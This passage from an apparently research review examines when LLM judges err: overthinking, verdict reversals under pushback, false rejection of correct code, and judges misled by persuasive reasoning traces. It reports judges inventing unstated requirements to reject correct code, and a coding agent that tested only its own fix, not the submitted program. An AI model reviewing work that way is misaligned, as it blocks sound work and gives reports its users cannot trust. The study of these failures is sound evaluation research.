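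More reasoning helped for most of that range. DeepSeek-R1-32B solved 28.2% of the problems with 500 tokens, 53.8% with 8,000 and 55.8% with 12,000, then fell to 54.9% with 16,000. The other model fell from 47.6% to 45.8% over the last step. On 198 graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1-32B peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and ended at 53.1%. These declines are small. The 0.9-point drop, for example, is about half a problem out of 60.

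Zhou and colleagues also report that beyond about 7,000 tokens, the model changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. But their own figures show accuracy rising between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, which can only happen if more answers become right than wrong. The counts are also impossible for 60 problems. From 12,000 tokens onward, the paper lists 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right, a net loss of 55 correct answers when the model had only about 33. The 7,000-token threshold and the flip rates are therefore best disregarded.

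The researchers read a sample of 80 right-to-wrong changes by hand. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. In one counting problem, it had the correct answer of 220 at 4,000 tokens, then decided it had overcounted and settled on 198. In 16 cases, the model tried a different valid method and made a mistake in carrying it out. In the remaining 10, its output degenerated into repetition. A judge could fail in any of these ways, though none of these cases involved judging.

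Experiments that add "Wait" to extend a model's reasoning call for caution, because the word also prompts the model to doubt what it has just written. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) also found that accuracy first rises and then falls when experimenters prompt models to keep thinking, but it attributes this to the models' answers becoming more varied. A wider spread of answers may at first include the right one more often, and later make it less likely. If so, some of the "abandoned" answers were ones the model would not have given consistently anyway.

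### Whether length or confusion causes the errors

Zhou and colleagues checked their result by letting DeepSeek-R1-32B end its reasoning on its own. It got 71.9% right when it used fewer than 4,000 tokens and 44.7% right when it used more than 12,000. Accuracy showed a similar decline within the long traces. They take this as confirmation that overthinking occurs naturally, but note that the model may simply write more when it is uncertain.

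Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer reasoning goes with lower accuracy. The simplest task is to count the fruits when you have an apple and an orange, with irrelevant statements about probabilities or a piece of irrelevant code added to the prompt. The answer is always two. Other tasks were predicting a student's grade from facts about their lifestyle and solving logic puzzles with many clues. None of the tasks involved judging answers.

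The objection is that confusion may make a model both write more and answer wrongly, even if the extra length does no harm. The strength of the objection depends on which of the study's two main designs produced a result.

In the "natural" design, Gema and colleagues did not tell the models how long to think. They sampled five responses to each question, ranked them by length, and compared accuracy across the ranks. Every question contributes to every rank, so differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain the pattern. However, the longest of the five responses may well be the one in which the model got stuck, so confusion could still explain it.

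In the "controlled" design, the researchers requested a set amount of reasoning, using a budget and cues such as "think harder", and averaged all responses at each budget regardless of their actual length. This design avoids the objection because a model's confusion cannot determine which budget it receives. If accuracy falls as the budget grows, the request for more reasoning caused the fall. The added length may not be the only reason, since telling a model to think very hard could also make it treat a simple question as a trick question.

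Only some of the declines appear in the controlled design. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% on the fruit questions with irrelevant mathematics, and to about 80% on those with irrelevant code. When predicting grades, it relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Examples of other students and their grades largely corrected this.

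The largest drop came in the natural design, where DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% on fruit questions with five distractors. Its accuracy stayed flat when the experimenters set the reasoning budget. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* also reports that most models got worse on logic puzzles as their reasoning grew longer in the natural design, but in the controlled design the trends were mostly upward or too noisy to show a direction. So confusion could explain the results for DeepSeek R1 and much of the decline on puzzles, but not the results for Claude Opus 4 on counting. OpenAI's o3 held steady on the mathematical distractors and improved with more reasoning on the code ones, so even the controlled effect varies by model.

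*Know When to Stop* (2026) found that when a small model attempted competition problems, its wrong reasoning traces contained more unproductive self-reflection than correct traces of similar length. This hints that confusion has recognizable signs other than length.

The controlled results are relevant to judges because the answers a judge has to assess are potential distractors. Gema and colleagues read traces in which the model got distracted, considered the simple answer, and then returned to the distractors. This resembles the judge that reasoned at length about tuning-fork frequencies in the clinical question and then abandoned the right choice. But the same models kept their accuracy on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned, so longer reasoning seems to do harm only when the prompt contains misleading material, and it might not harm a judge whose prompt has none.

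Probing partial traces largely avoids the objection as well, because it compares a trace with its own earlier part. If the forced answer was right at 4,000 tokens and wrong at 8,000, stopping at 4,000 would have been better, whether or not the model was confused. But the experimenter must choose the cutoff in advance. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) compares each trace that ends in a wrong answer with the last point at which its answer was correct. This is a good way to find what went wrong, but it would exaggerate the benefit of stopping early, since nobody knows at the time which correct answer will be the last.

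### How often judges change their verdicts

Any count of reversals has to be compared with the number that chance alone produces. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the runs disagreed with the judge's majority verdict. Two single runs would disagree with each other more often, up to about 23% of the time if ties are ignored, because either one can differ from the majority.

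That is probably near the upper end of what chance produces. Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality, kept the models' default randomness, and shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of the flips may come from position bias. The flip rate also varied widely between questions, with about a third having no flips and more than a quarter having rates above 20%.

Judges can be almost perfectly repeatable when their sampling is less random. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini compare 100 pairs of chatbot answers with sampling randomness turned off. When they repeated the request, 2 of the 200 verdicts changed. When they asked the judge in neutral terms to reconsider, none changed. The rate at which verdicts change by chance therefore depends on the setup, so a study of reasoning needs its own repeated runs to measure it.

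In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) had five models give yes-or-no verdicts on 100 moral scenarios, such as trolley problems, with thinking mode on and off. Madur ran each scenario three times per mode and compared the majority verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each changed 1% of their verdicts between modes, GPT-5.5 changed 6%, DeepSeek-V3.1 changed 8% and Qwen3.5 changed 9%. Chance could account for a good part of these changes, because the three runs within a single mode disagreed on between 0 and 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model.

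The models judged conduct, not other models' answers, and the scenarios have no agreed correct verdicts, so none of the changes can be called harmful or helpful. Claude used an average of only 33 reasoning tokens, barely a sentence or two, while Qwen3.5 used 2,639. Claude's stability is therefore weak evidence about the effect of longer reasoning. Gemini's is stronger evidence, since it used 532 tokens and changed just as few verdicts, although its "off" setting still allowed minimal thinking. In all five models, thinking changed the ethical theory the model cited more often than it changed the verdict.

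Dutta and Moharir found far larger effects when they challenged the judge's verdicts. After each verdict, they sent a message that favored the other answer by expressing doubt, citing experts who disagreed, or offering reasons. This reversed 49% of verdicts overall and 74% when the message cited experts. In a second test, they chose which answer to favor without regard to the judge's verdict, and 19.4% of verdicts changed. The judges switched away from the favored answer about as often as toward it, so the messages seem to have made verdicts less stable more than they moved them toward the favored answer.

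| Study | What differed between the verdicts | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dutta and Moharir | Nothing, randomness off | 1% |
| Dutta and Moharir | Neutral request to reconsider | 0% |
| Madur | Thinking mode switched on | 1% to 9% |
| Yagubyan | Random sampling and answer order, with closely matched answers | 13.6% (against the majority) |
| Dutta and Moharir | Challenge favoring an answer picked independently | 19.4% |
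| Dutta and Moharir | Challenge favoring the other answer | 49% |

Dutta and Moharir had human preferences for 86 of the pairs, and the judges' first verdicts matched those preferences 68% of the time. Challenges favoring the other answer overturned 45% of the right verdicts and 54% of the wrong ones, so 64% of the changes were harmful. Under the break-even rule, those rates cut accuracy by about 13 points. A judge that ignored which answer was better would give up right and wrong verdicts equally often, and these judges' two rates differed by only nine points.

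Some changed verdicts later reverted to the original. In a sequence of challenges, the share of verdicts that differed from the original was 10.2% after an expression of doubt, rose to 39.0% after an appeal to experts, and fell to 18.6% after a message offering reasons.

These challenges came from outside the judges, which don't produce long reasoning traces. A reasoning judge that writes "wait, let me reconsider" might be challenging itself in a similar way, but the neutral control is a reason not to assume so, because inviting a judge to reconsider without giving an argument changed nothing. Asking a judge to explain its verdict or look for faults is less neutral and can itself cause flips.

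The direction of changed verdicts matters more than their number. In the RewardBench comparison by Jayarao and colleagues, turning reasoning on changed about 18% of Qwen3-4B's verdicts in maths and coding. Chance alone can produce a similar rate of disagreement when the answers are closely matched, but reasoning corrected about ten verdicts for every one it made wrong, an imbalance far too large to be chance.

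A judge's response can also be cut off before it reaches a verdict. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that a limit of 4,096 tokens made about 24% of one judge's verdicts unreadable for this reason. An evaluator who counted these as errors would see accuracy fall with longer reasoning, when the judge had only run out of tokens. Requiring a fixed output format removed the problem.

### Preferences in a judge's activations

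A judge may give a wrong verdict even when it has the information to give the right one. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) looked for that information in the judges' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Without changing the judge, they trained a small classifier to predict which answer humans preferred, using the activations at the point where the judge gives its verdict.

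The largest gap appeared on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer looks better on the surface. Even after Mukherjee and Sitaram averaged over both orders of the answers, the verdicts of 50 open judges matched the human labels 45.6% of the time on average, below chance, compared with 84.6% for the classifier.

Part of that gap comes from a shortcut, because the classifier learned from human labels and always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% on this benchmark. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the classifier still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they trained it on shuffled labels. On JudgeBench, where length barely helps, it scored 54.8%, about the same as the 54.5% for the judges' order-averaged verdicts. It also had no advantage when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric.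 So the activations contain useful extra information mainly where surface features mislead the judge.

Mukherjee and Sitaram show that a classifier can read the preference from the activations, and that editing activations in the middle layers can change the verdict. They do not claim to show that the judge used the preference the classifier found. A classifier trained on human labels may pick up a pattern that does not affect the judge's decision, so these results do not establish that the judge "knew" the right answer.

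The result also does not show that judges lose knowledge while they reason. The measurements come from a single moment, just before the judge gives its verdict, and the "middle" of the network means its middle layers, not the middle of a reasoning trace. If anything, a preference that is still readable at that moment has not been lost. To find out whether reasoning weakens the preference, a researcher would have to apply the classifier before the reasoning starts and at several points along the trace, and make the judge give a verdict at each point. A harmful reversal in which the classifier's reading stayed correct would suggest that the judge had stopped using the information. If the reading became wrong along with the verdict, the reasoning would probably have changed the judge's underlying assessment too.

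## Finding faults in correct answers

In Dutta and Moharir's experiments, judges never changed a verdict when asked in neutral terms to reconsider it. Asking a judge to explain what is wrong with an answer and then repair it pushes the judge more strongly towards rejection. Researchers have studied this mainly in code review, where a model decides whether a program meets a written requirement. Code suits this research because tests can check the model's verdict.

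The first studies found that models rejected far more correct programs when they also had to explain and fix them. A replication with newer models found a much smaller effect, part of which came from programs labeled correct that were actually defective. Both studies asked for the verdict before the explanation, so they provide little evidence about longer deliberation. In another experiment, false rejections fell when the reasoning came before the verdict.

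### The original finding

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, asked three models to judge programs that were all correct. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the programs when it gave only a verdict, 22.0% when it also had to explain, and 11.0% when it had to explain and propose a fix. Gemini 2.0 Flash's acceptance rate fell much less, from 59.1% to 53.0%. Because the test included no buggy programs, these figures can't show whether the models became worse at telling good code from bad or only became stricter.

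Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, paired each correct program with a buggy one. The 737 pairs came from HumanEval, MBPP (a set of basic programming problems) and QuixBugs (40 classic algorithms with known bugs). Five models judged each program under three prompts. On average across models and benchmarks, they wrongly rejected 41.9% of the correct programs when asked for a verdict only, 51.0% when asked for a verdict and an explanation, and 60.7% when asked for a fix as well. They wrongly accepted 11.5% of the buggy programs under the first prompt and 7.9% under the last.

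For some models, the full prompt did much more harm than good. On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 43 of the 164 correct programs under the verdict-only prompt and 120 under the full prompt. The full prompt also led it to reject the 4 buggy programs it had previously accepted, but its overall accuracy on correct and buggy programs fell from about 86% to 63%.

The full prompt raised every model's false rejection rate on every benchmark, by 3.8 to 52 points. Asking only for an explanation raised GPT-4o's rate on HumanEval from 26.2% to 58.5%, but lowered the rate of Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter open model, on all three benchmarks.

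### Giving the verdict before the explanation

Under the full prompt, the model first answers YES or NO. If the answer is NO, it explains why and then fixes the code. The explanation comes after the verdict, so it can't have influenced it, but the demand to justify and repair a rejection is already in the prompt and can influence the verdict. The experiment therefore tests the effect of that demand, not of thinking longer before deciding.

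Some explanations contradicted the verdicts they followed. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to check whether each explanation supported its verdict, and found 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's own reviews. In 93% of these, it had rejected the program and then written an explanation in its favour.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested the order of verdict and reason. Twelve models reviewed 114 pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, one module at a time. By default, they gave a verdict followed by a short reason. Eleven of the twelve missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the share of correct modules rejected ranged from 2% to 59%.

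Mahmud then separately varied whether the reason came before or after the verdict and whether the prompt included an instruction to trace the circuit's behaviour step by step. The table gives the percentage of correct modules that each judge rejected.

| Judge | Verdict, then short reason | Verdict, then tracing | Short reason, then verdict | Tracing, then verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8 | 61.4 | 33.3 | 19.3 |
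| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5 | 58.8 | 23.7 | 18.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6 | 34.2 | 27.2 | 15.8 |

Tracing before the verdict cut false rejections by more than half for all three judges, whereas tracing afterward roughly tripled the length of the output without improving accuracy on average. In one case, Gemma 4 labeled a module correct, then wrote in its explanation that the module computed XOR where the specification required XNOR. Fifteen responses had this kind of contradiction, and all fifteen verdicts were correct when the judge gave its reason first.

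Part of the improvement came from leniency. With tracing first, GPT-4.1 accepted 8.8% of buggy modules instead of 1.8%, and GPT-4.1 mini accepted 14.0% instead of 2.6%. Gemma's rate stayed at 3.5%. All three judges still gained 11 to 16 points in overall accuracy, so they got better at telling correct modules from buggy ones. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy barely changed, because its false rejections fell from 41.2% to 28.9% while its false acceptances rose from 26.3% to 36.0%.

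Mahmud chose the three judges in the table because they gained the most from reasoning first. The other nine ranged from losing 1.3 points of accuracy to gaining 4.8. Several of those nine already reasoned at length before answering, so they had less to gain from the new order.

### The replication

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, reused Jin and Chen's programs and prompts with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. Farrag also added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks and checked the labels against the strongest public tests, leaving 424 correct and 612 buggy programs.

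The reviewers wrongly rejected 10.6% of the correct audited programs when asked only for a verdict, 14.0% when also asked for an explanation, and 16.0% when asked for an explanation and a fix. In paired comparisons of each reviewer's verdicts on the same program, the full prompt raised the false rejection rate by 5.4 points over the verdict-only prompt, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.0 to 6.7. Before the main run, Farrag had set five points as the smallest rise that would justify switching prompts. The interval includes smaller rises, so it is unclear whether the effect is large enough to matter in practice.

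Of 2,537 paired verdicts on correct programs, 158 changed from acceptance to rejection under the full prompt and 22 changed the other way. Some of these changes were probably due to chance, since 2.6% of verdicts changed when Farrag happened to collect two answers to the same request. But chance alone would not produce about seven times as many changes in one direction as in the other.

All six reviewers rejected more correct programs under the full prompt than under the verdict-only prompt. The rejection rate rose least for GPT-6 Luna, by 2.6 points, and most for Qwen 3.8 Flash, by 8.3 points. GPT-6 Luna had already rejected a quarter of the correct programs under the verdict-only prompt. Two larger models that Farrag tested separately were less affected. The rate rose by 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 7.8 for Claude Haiku 5.5, and by 2.1 points for Qwen 3.7 Plus.

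These reviewers ran with their default reasoning settings or, in Haiku's case, at high effort, so they may have reasoned before they began their visible answers. The request for a fix could have changed that hidden reasoning, but the experiment did not compare different amounts of it.

The next table separates the effect of the new reviewers from that of the labels. Its last row uses labels that Farrag corrected further after the audit.

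| Reviewers and labels | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, explain and fix | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 18.8 |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 5.4 |
| Six newer models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% | 5.4 |
| Six newer models, further corrected labels | 3.7% | 5.9% | 2.2 |

Most of the difference between the two studies appears before any label changes. Newer models are the obvious explanation, but the sampling settings, system prompt and means of access also changed, and Farrag does not try to separate their effects. The full prompt had a similar relative effect in both studies, multiplying false rejections by 1.45 in the original and by 1.37 to 1.51 in the replication, depending on the scoring, before the final correction of the labels.

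### Defective programs with correct labels

Measuring false rejection requires programs that really are correct. MBPP supplied most of the original pairs, but each of its released test files defined three checks and never ran them, so every program that loaded counted as passing. When Farrag ran the checks, 26 of the 533 supposedly correct entries failed.

MBPP's 533 pairs also cover only 91 different requirements, so the same correct program appears about six times on average. Eight defective programs together counted as correct 46 times, and a reviewer that noticed the defect in one of them could lose several points.

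Some programs that passed the stronger tests were still incorrect. One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the program accepted in the audit returns 6, but 6 factorial is 720, which is not divisible by 7. Farrag later searched for inputs that would make the remaining programs fail, partly by following up the reviewers' objections, and found that 79 of the 424 programs accepted in the audit were defective.

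A perfect reviewer would have rejected all 79 and so had a false rejection rate of 18.6% on the audited labels, higher than the 16.0% the real reviewers scored under the full prompt. With this much label error, a higher measured false rejection rate could mean a better judge.

After Farrag removed these programs and restored some that the audit had wrongly excluded, false rejection was 3.7% under the verdict-only prompt and 5.9% under the full prompt. The increase between prompts fell from 5.4 percentage points to 2.2. Label errors had therefore inflated both the number of false rejections and the apparent harm from the full prompt. If a reviewer accepts a defective program that was mislabeled as correct, then rejects it under the full prompt, the benchmark counts this correction as a harmful reversal.

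The corrected figures may be slightly too low. Farrag searched hardest among programs that at least one reviewer had rejected, so defects in programs that everyone accepted are more likely to have been missed. The figures also depend on what counts as a defect. Some of the 79 programs fail only at a numeric limit, for example when an integer becomes too large for Java to store. If those count as correct, the rates are 5.0% and 8.7%, a rise of 3.7 points.

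Label errors can also make judges look too lenient. Mahmud found six supposedly buggy circuit modules that did the same thing as their correct counterparts and failed the tests only because of how the simulator handled timing. These six accounted for half of the bugs the twelve models had apparently missed.

### Why judges reject correct code

Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejections by their main complaint. Nearly half (48.2%) alleged a logic error, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. Another 14.1% cited a violation of a requirement the task never stated. Supposed mistakes at boundary values made up 13.2%, and misreadings of the requirement 11.7%. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

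Invented requirements are probably the clearest of these failures, because a reader can check them against the task. Mahmud found them in circuit review too, where models flagged a module's timing, reset style or coding conventions as faults although the specification set no requirements for them. Alleged logic errors are harder to interpret. Jin and Chen warned that their reference programs might not always match the intended behaviour, and Farrag's results support this warning. A systematic check newly identified 39 programs as defective, and at least one reviewer had already named the defect in 29 of them. Some of the complaints originally counted as unfounded may therefore have been right.

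In their 2025 study, Jin and Chen suggest that a request to explain and fix leads the model to assume that a flaw exists. This is plausible because two of the full prompt's three steps apply only to faulty code. But in their 2026 paper, they raise the possibility that the prompt might instead signal a stricter standard. The fall in false acceptances fits both explanations. A prompt that also demanded detailed evidence for a YES would help to distinguish them, but neither study tried one.

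Under either explanation, making a judge stricter is only useful if it catches bugs it would otherwise miss. The older models had room to improve, since they accepted 11.5% of buggy programs under the verdict-only prompt. On the corrected labels, Farrag's reviewers accepted only 1.0%, and the full prompt reduced this to 0.8%. The stricter standard had almost no wrong acceptances left to correct, but it could still lead the reviewers to reject correct programs.

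Laddha and colleagues tested strictness and reasoning together. They added a system prompt that told the judge to act as a highly critical academic reviewer, penalise missing steps and lower the score when uncertain. Another prompt described a supportive teacher who gives partial credit. The judges marked answers against a reference, as in the main experiment, and gave either a one-word verdict or a reasoned one. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four of the five judges.

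| Judge | Verdict | No added prompt | Strict reviewer | Lenient teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Quick | 88.2 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | Reasoned | 87.6 | 75.7 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Quick | 86.8 | 86.7 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reasoned | 83.7 | 78.3 | 81.3 |
| Phi-4 | Quick | 89.6 | 89.8 | 89.3 |
| Phi-4 | Reasoned | 87.2 | 87.3 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | Quick | 89.5 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
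| Qwen3-14B | Reasoned | 87.9 | 87.8 | 88.0 |

Under the strict prompt, Phi-4-mini lost 11.9 points when it reasoned but only 1.4 when it answered at once. Llama 3.1 8B showed a smaller effect of the same kind. Laddha and colleagues attribute Phi-4-mini's loss to the judge second-guessing correct answers and rejecting them. This experiment put the reasoning before the verdict, unlike the code-review prompts, so it is better evidence that deliberation can lead a judge to make errors when it is told to be strict.

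Conflicting instructions may have contributed. The ordinary judging prompt tells the judge to consider only the final answer, while the strict one tells it to penalise missing steps. A judge that writes out its reasoning has more opportunity to apply the strict instruction.

Reasoning did not make judges more vulnerable to every slanted instruction, though. Under the lenient prompt, Llama dropped 10.2 points when it answered at once and only 2.4 when it reasoned. The strict prompt hardly affected the two larger judges in the table, with or without reasoning.

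### What the richer prompt gains and costs

A programmer who gets only a verdict may know that something is wrong but not where to look. In one of Farrag's cases, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected a function for finding the greatest common divisor. The model traced the inputs 35 and 21 through the code, showed that the function would call itself forever with the same values, and moved one term to fix it. The repaired function passed its tests.

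This was typical for buggy programs. When reviewers correctly rejected one under the full prompt, 93.1% of their fixes passed the task's tests. The figure was 85.1% on the two hardest sets of tests, so the easier tests probably let some faulty fixes through. Model judges found that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted bug.

Fixes for correct programs were riskier. Of the fixes reviewers proposed for programs still considered correct after Farrag's corrections, 28.9% failed the tests or did not run. Applying a reviewer's edits automatically could therefore introduce a bug into a correct program.

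Whether the gains outweigh the false alarms depends on the share *p* of submissions that are buggy. A reviewer that wrongly rejects a fraction *f* of correct submissions raises 100(1 − *p*)*f* false alarms per 100 submissions. The table applies this formula to the corrected rates. Farrag gives the cases with 10 and 30 buggy programs, and the first row extends the calculation to a project where bugs are rare.

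| Buggy programs per 100 | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, explain and fix | Fixes for buggy programs that pass the tests | Share of explain-and-fix rejections that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 85% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 35% |
| 30 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 27.7 | 12% |

When 10 programs are buggy, the team gets about nine usable fixes and two extra false alarms, which seems worthwhile if someone reads the reviews. When only one is buggy, the team gets about one fix and the same two extra false alarms, and most rejections are wrong. An automated system that uses only the verdict gets the extra false alarms without benefiting from the explanations or fixes. On the audited labels, before the later corrections, the team would get 4.9 extra false alarms instead of two when 10 programs are buggy.

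### Attempts to reduce false rejections

Jin and Chen (2025) proposed two alternative prompts that don't require a fix. The two-phase prompt tells the model to list everything the program must do to meet the requirement, then check the code against each item before giving a verdict. The behavioural comparison prompt tells the model to describe what the program should do and what it does, then compare the two.

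On HumanEval, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of correct programs with the verdict-only prompt, 72.0% with the two-phase prompt and 85.4% with the behavioural comparison. Each new prompt beat the verdict-only one in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. On MBPP, however, the two-phase prompt lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 63.7% to 48.3%.

Both prompts make the model do more work before it decides, so their success agrees with Mahmud's result and is evidence against the idea that deliberation itself causes false rejections. But Jin and Chen tested them only on correct programs. A model that accepted everything would have scored 100%, so some or all of the improvement could come from leniency.

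In the 2026 study, Jin and Chen used the proposed fix as evidence about the original program. Their "fix-guided verification filter" runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs written by a model, and then applies these rules:

- If both versions pass and give the same outputs, the fix changed nothing that mattered, so the filter changes the rejection to an acceptance.
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the filter also accepts the original.
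- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the model judges again with the failed tests in view, for up to two rounds. The rejection stands if this settles nothing.

The filter cut average false rejection from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptance rose slightly for most models. The second rule in particular carries this risk, since a bad repair doesn't prove that the original program was correct.

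In Farrag's replication, the filter reversed only 62 of 195 false rejections of Python programs, partly because many of the others were in fact justified. In 82 cases, the original program and the fix gave different outputs on some generated input. The requirement supported the fix's output in 57 of these cases and the original's in only two. After Farrag set aside the programs known to be defective, the filter reversed 30 of the remaining 58 false rejections.

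The filter also needs tests that run. When MBPP's checks did not run, it turned 19 correct rejections of buggy programs into acceptances, compared with 11 when they did. A team with good tests could run them on the submitted program directly, so the filter is most useful where tests are limited and the comparison with the fix provides extra evidence.

Farrag also showed reviewers the program's output on the examples in its requirement. This lowered the false rejection rate under the full prompt by 1.5 points, but the rate was still higher than under the verdict-only prompt. On the corrected labels, the reduction was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Programs that fail only on unusual inputs will pass these examples, so the results may give a reviewer little reason to change its verdict.

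Letting the reviewer run code did not solve the problem. Farrag gave OpenAI's Codex coding agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, the audited Python programs from HumanEval and permission to execute them. The agent accepted none of the buggy programs but rejected 18.2% of the correct ones, compared with an average of 8.8% for the six ordinary reviewers. It issued commands in 171 of its 300 reviews. In 168 of those, it replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix, so it never tested whether the original program was broken.

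## Following the argument of a wrong answer

Judges sometimes reject correct programs because they are too suspicious, but they also accept wrong answers because the arguments for them sound right. Most experiments on the second mistake change what the judge reads, not how long it reasons. Weaker judges accepted far more wrong answers when they could read the reasoning behind them. Stronger judges sometimes used that reasoning to find errors, but they also rejected more correct answers. One model's reasoning misled every judge that read it.

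### Answers with and without their reasoning

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested whether judges assess answers more accurately when they can read the answering model's reasoning. The answering model wrote a reasoning trace and then a short answer to each of 500 questions per test set. Ten judges saw the question and answer with or without the trace. They had no reference answer and gave a one-word verdict, "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. "Uncertain" counted as a rejection, so some false rejections may reflect only mild doubt.

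On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% correctly. The table shows how six of the judges marked those answers, in percent.

| Judge | Accepted, answer only | Accepted, with reasoning | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8 | 88.0 | 58.2 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.4 | 79.0 | 54.0 | 41.4 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 32.2 | 63.6 | 79.4 | 52.8 |
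| GPT-4o | 44.0 | 41.2 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8 | 35.4 | 63.4 | 76.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 | 18.8 | 75.8 | 84.0 |

Tu and colleagues class the last three as strong judges, based on their size and how well they answer such questions themselves. All seven weaker judges lost accuracy when they saw the reasoning, even GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had been the most accurate of all ten when it saw only the answers.

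In 34.0% of all cases, Qwen3-8B rejected a wrong answer when it saw the answer alone but accepted it when it saw the reasoning. Its verdicts on bare answers were right in 58.2% of cases, so the reasoning overturned more than half of those correct verdicts. Claude made the same switch in 0.6% of cases and switched from accepting a wrong answer to rejecting it in 16.6%.

One question asked who the girl is in Green Day's "21 Guns". The trace starts by placing the song on the wrong album, then introduces a fan with a supposed connection to the band and builds a case for her as the answer. The steps after the first mistake are consistent with one another, and Tu and colleagues suggest that this consistency is what misleads weaker judges.

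### More false rejections from strong judges

Claude's gain on Natural Questions came with a rise in false rejections, from 2.2% to 10.2% of all cases. Few of the answers were correct, so these false rejections amounted to 44% of the correct answers, up from 9%. DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected 25% of the correct answers, also up from 9%.

Reading the reasoning still raised Claude's overall accuracy because more than three quarters of the answers were wrong. If half had been correct and Claude's error rates had stayed the same, reading the reasoning would have lowered its accuracy from about 81% to 74%. DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy would still have risen, but by less than 3 points instead of almost 13.

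On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more correct ones when they saw the reasoning. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and accuracy fell by 0.4 and 1.8 points, respectively. DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected 68% of the correct answers when it saw the reasoning and 38% when it didn't. The paper's figures for Claude on this test set contradict one another. The judges may have rejected more correct answers because the traces are full of phrases like "maybe" and "let me make sure", and the judges had to reply "uncertain" unless they were sure.

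The effect of seeing the reasoning also depended on which model wrote the answers. When Qwen3-32B wrote them, Claude's accuracy on Natural Questions fell slightly, from 73.0% to 70.4%. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote them, Claude's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 55.8% and GPT-4o's from 88.0% to 51.6%. GPT-4o accepted 91.6% of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, almost as many as the weak judges did, although only 46.4% were correct. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's traces look plausible and well structured even when they are wrong.

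### High accuracy on mostly correct answers

On GSM8K, the grade-school maths set, weak judges scored much higher when they read the reasoning. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. But 94.0% of the answers were correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored almost as well, and Qwen3-8B accepted 99.0% of all answers. It accepted 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12 when it saw no reasoning.

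On MATH500, a set of harder competition problems, the results depended heavily on the mix of correct and wrong answers. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 85.0% to 86.6% on the full set, where 84.8% of the answers were correct. On a balanced subset that Tu and colleagues built from 70 correct and 70 wrong answers, its accuracy fell from 67.9% to 57.9%, and it accepted 59 of the wrong answers instead of 37. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on this subset fell from 80.0% to 56.4% and GPT-4o's from 95.7% to 90.0%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 52.9% to 63.6%.

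### Inserting irrelevant and false sentences

To find out what in the reasoning affected the verdict, Tu and colleagues inserted a few true but irrelevant sentences of general knowledge into the traces, for example that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. In other versions, they made these sentences false, for instance by changing 365 days to 100. The table gives the percentage of answers each judge accepted. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and 44.8% of them were correct.

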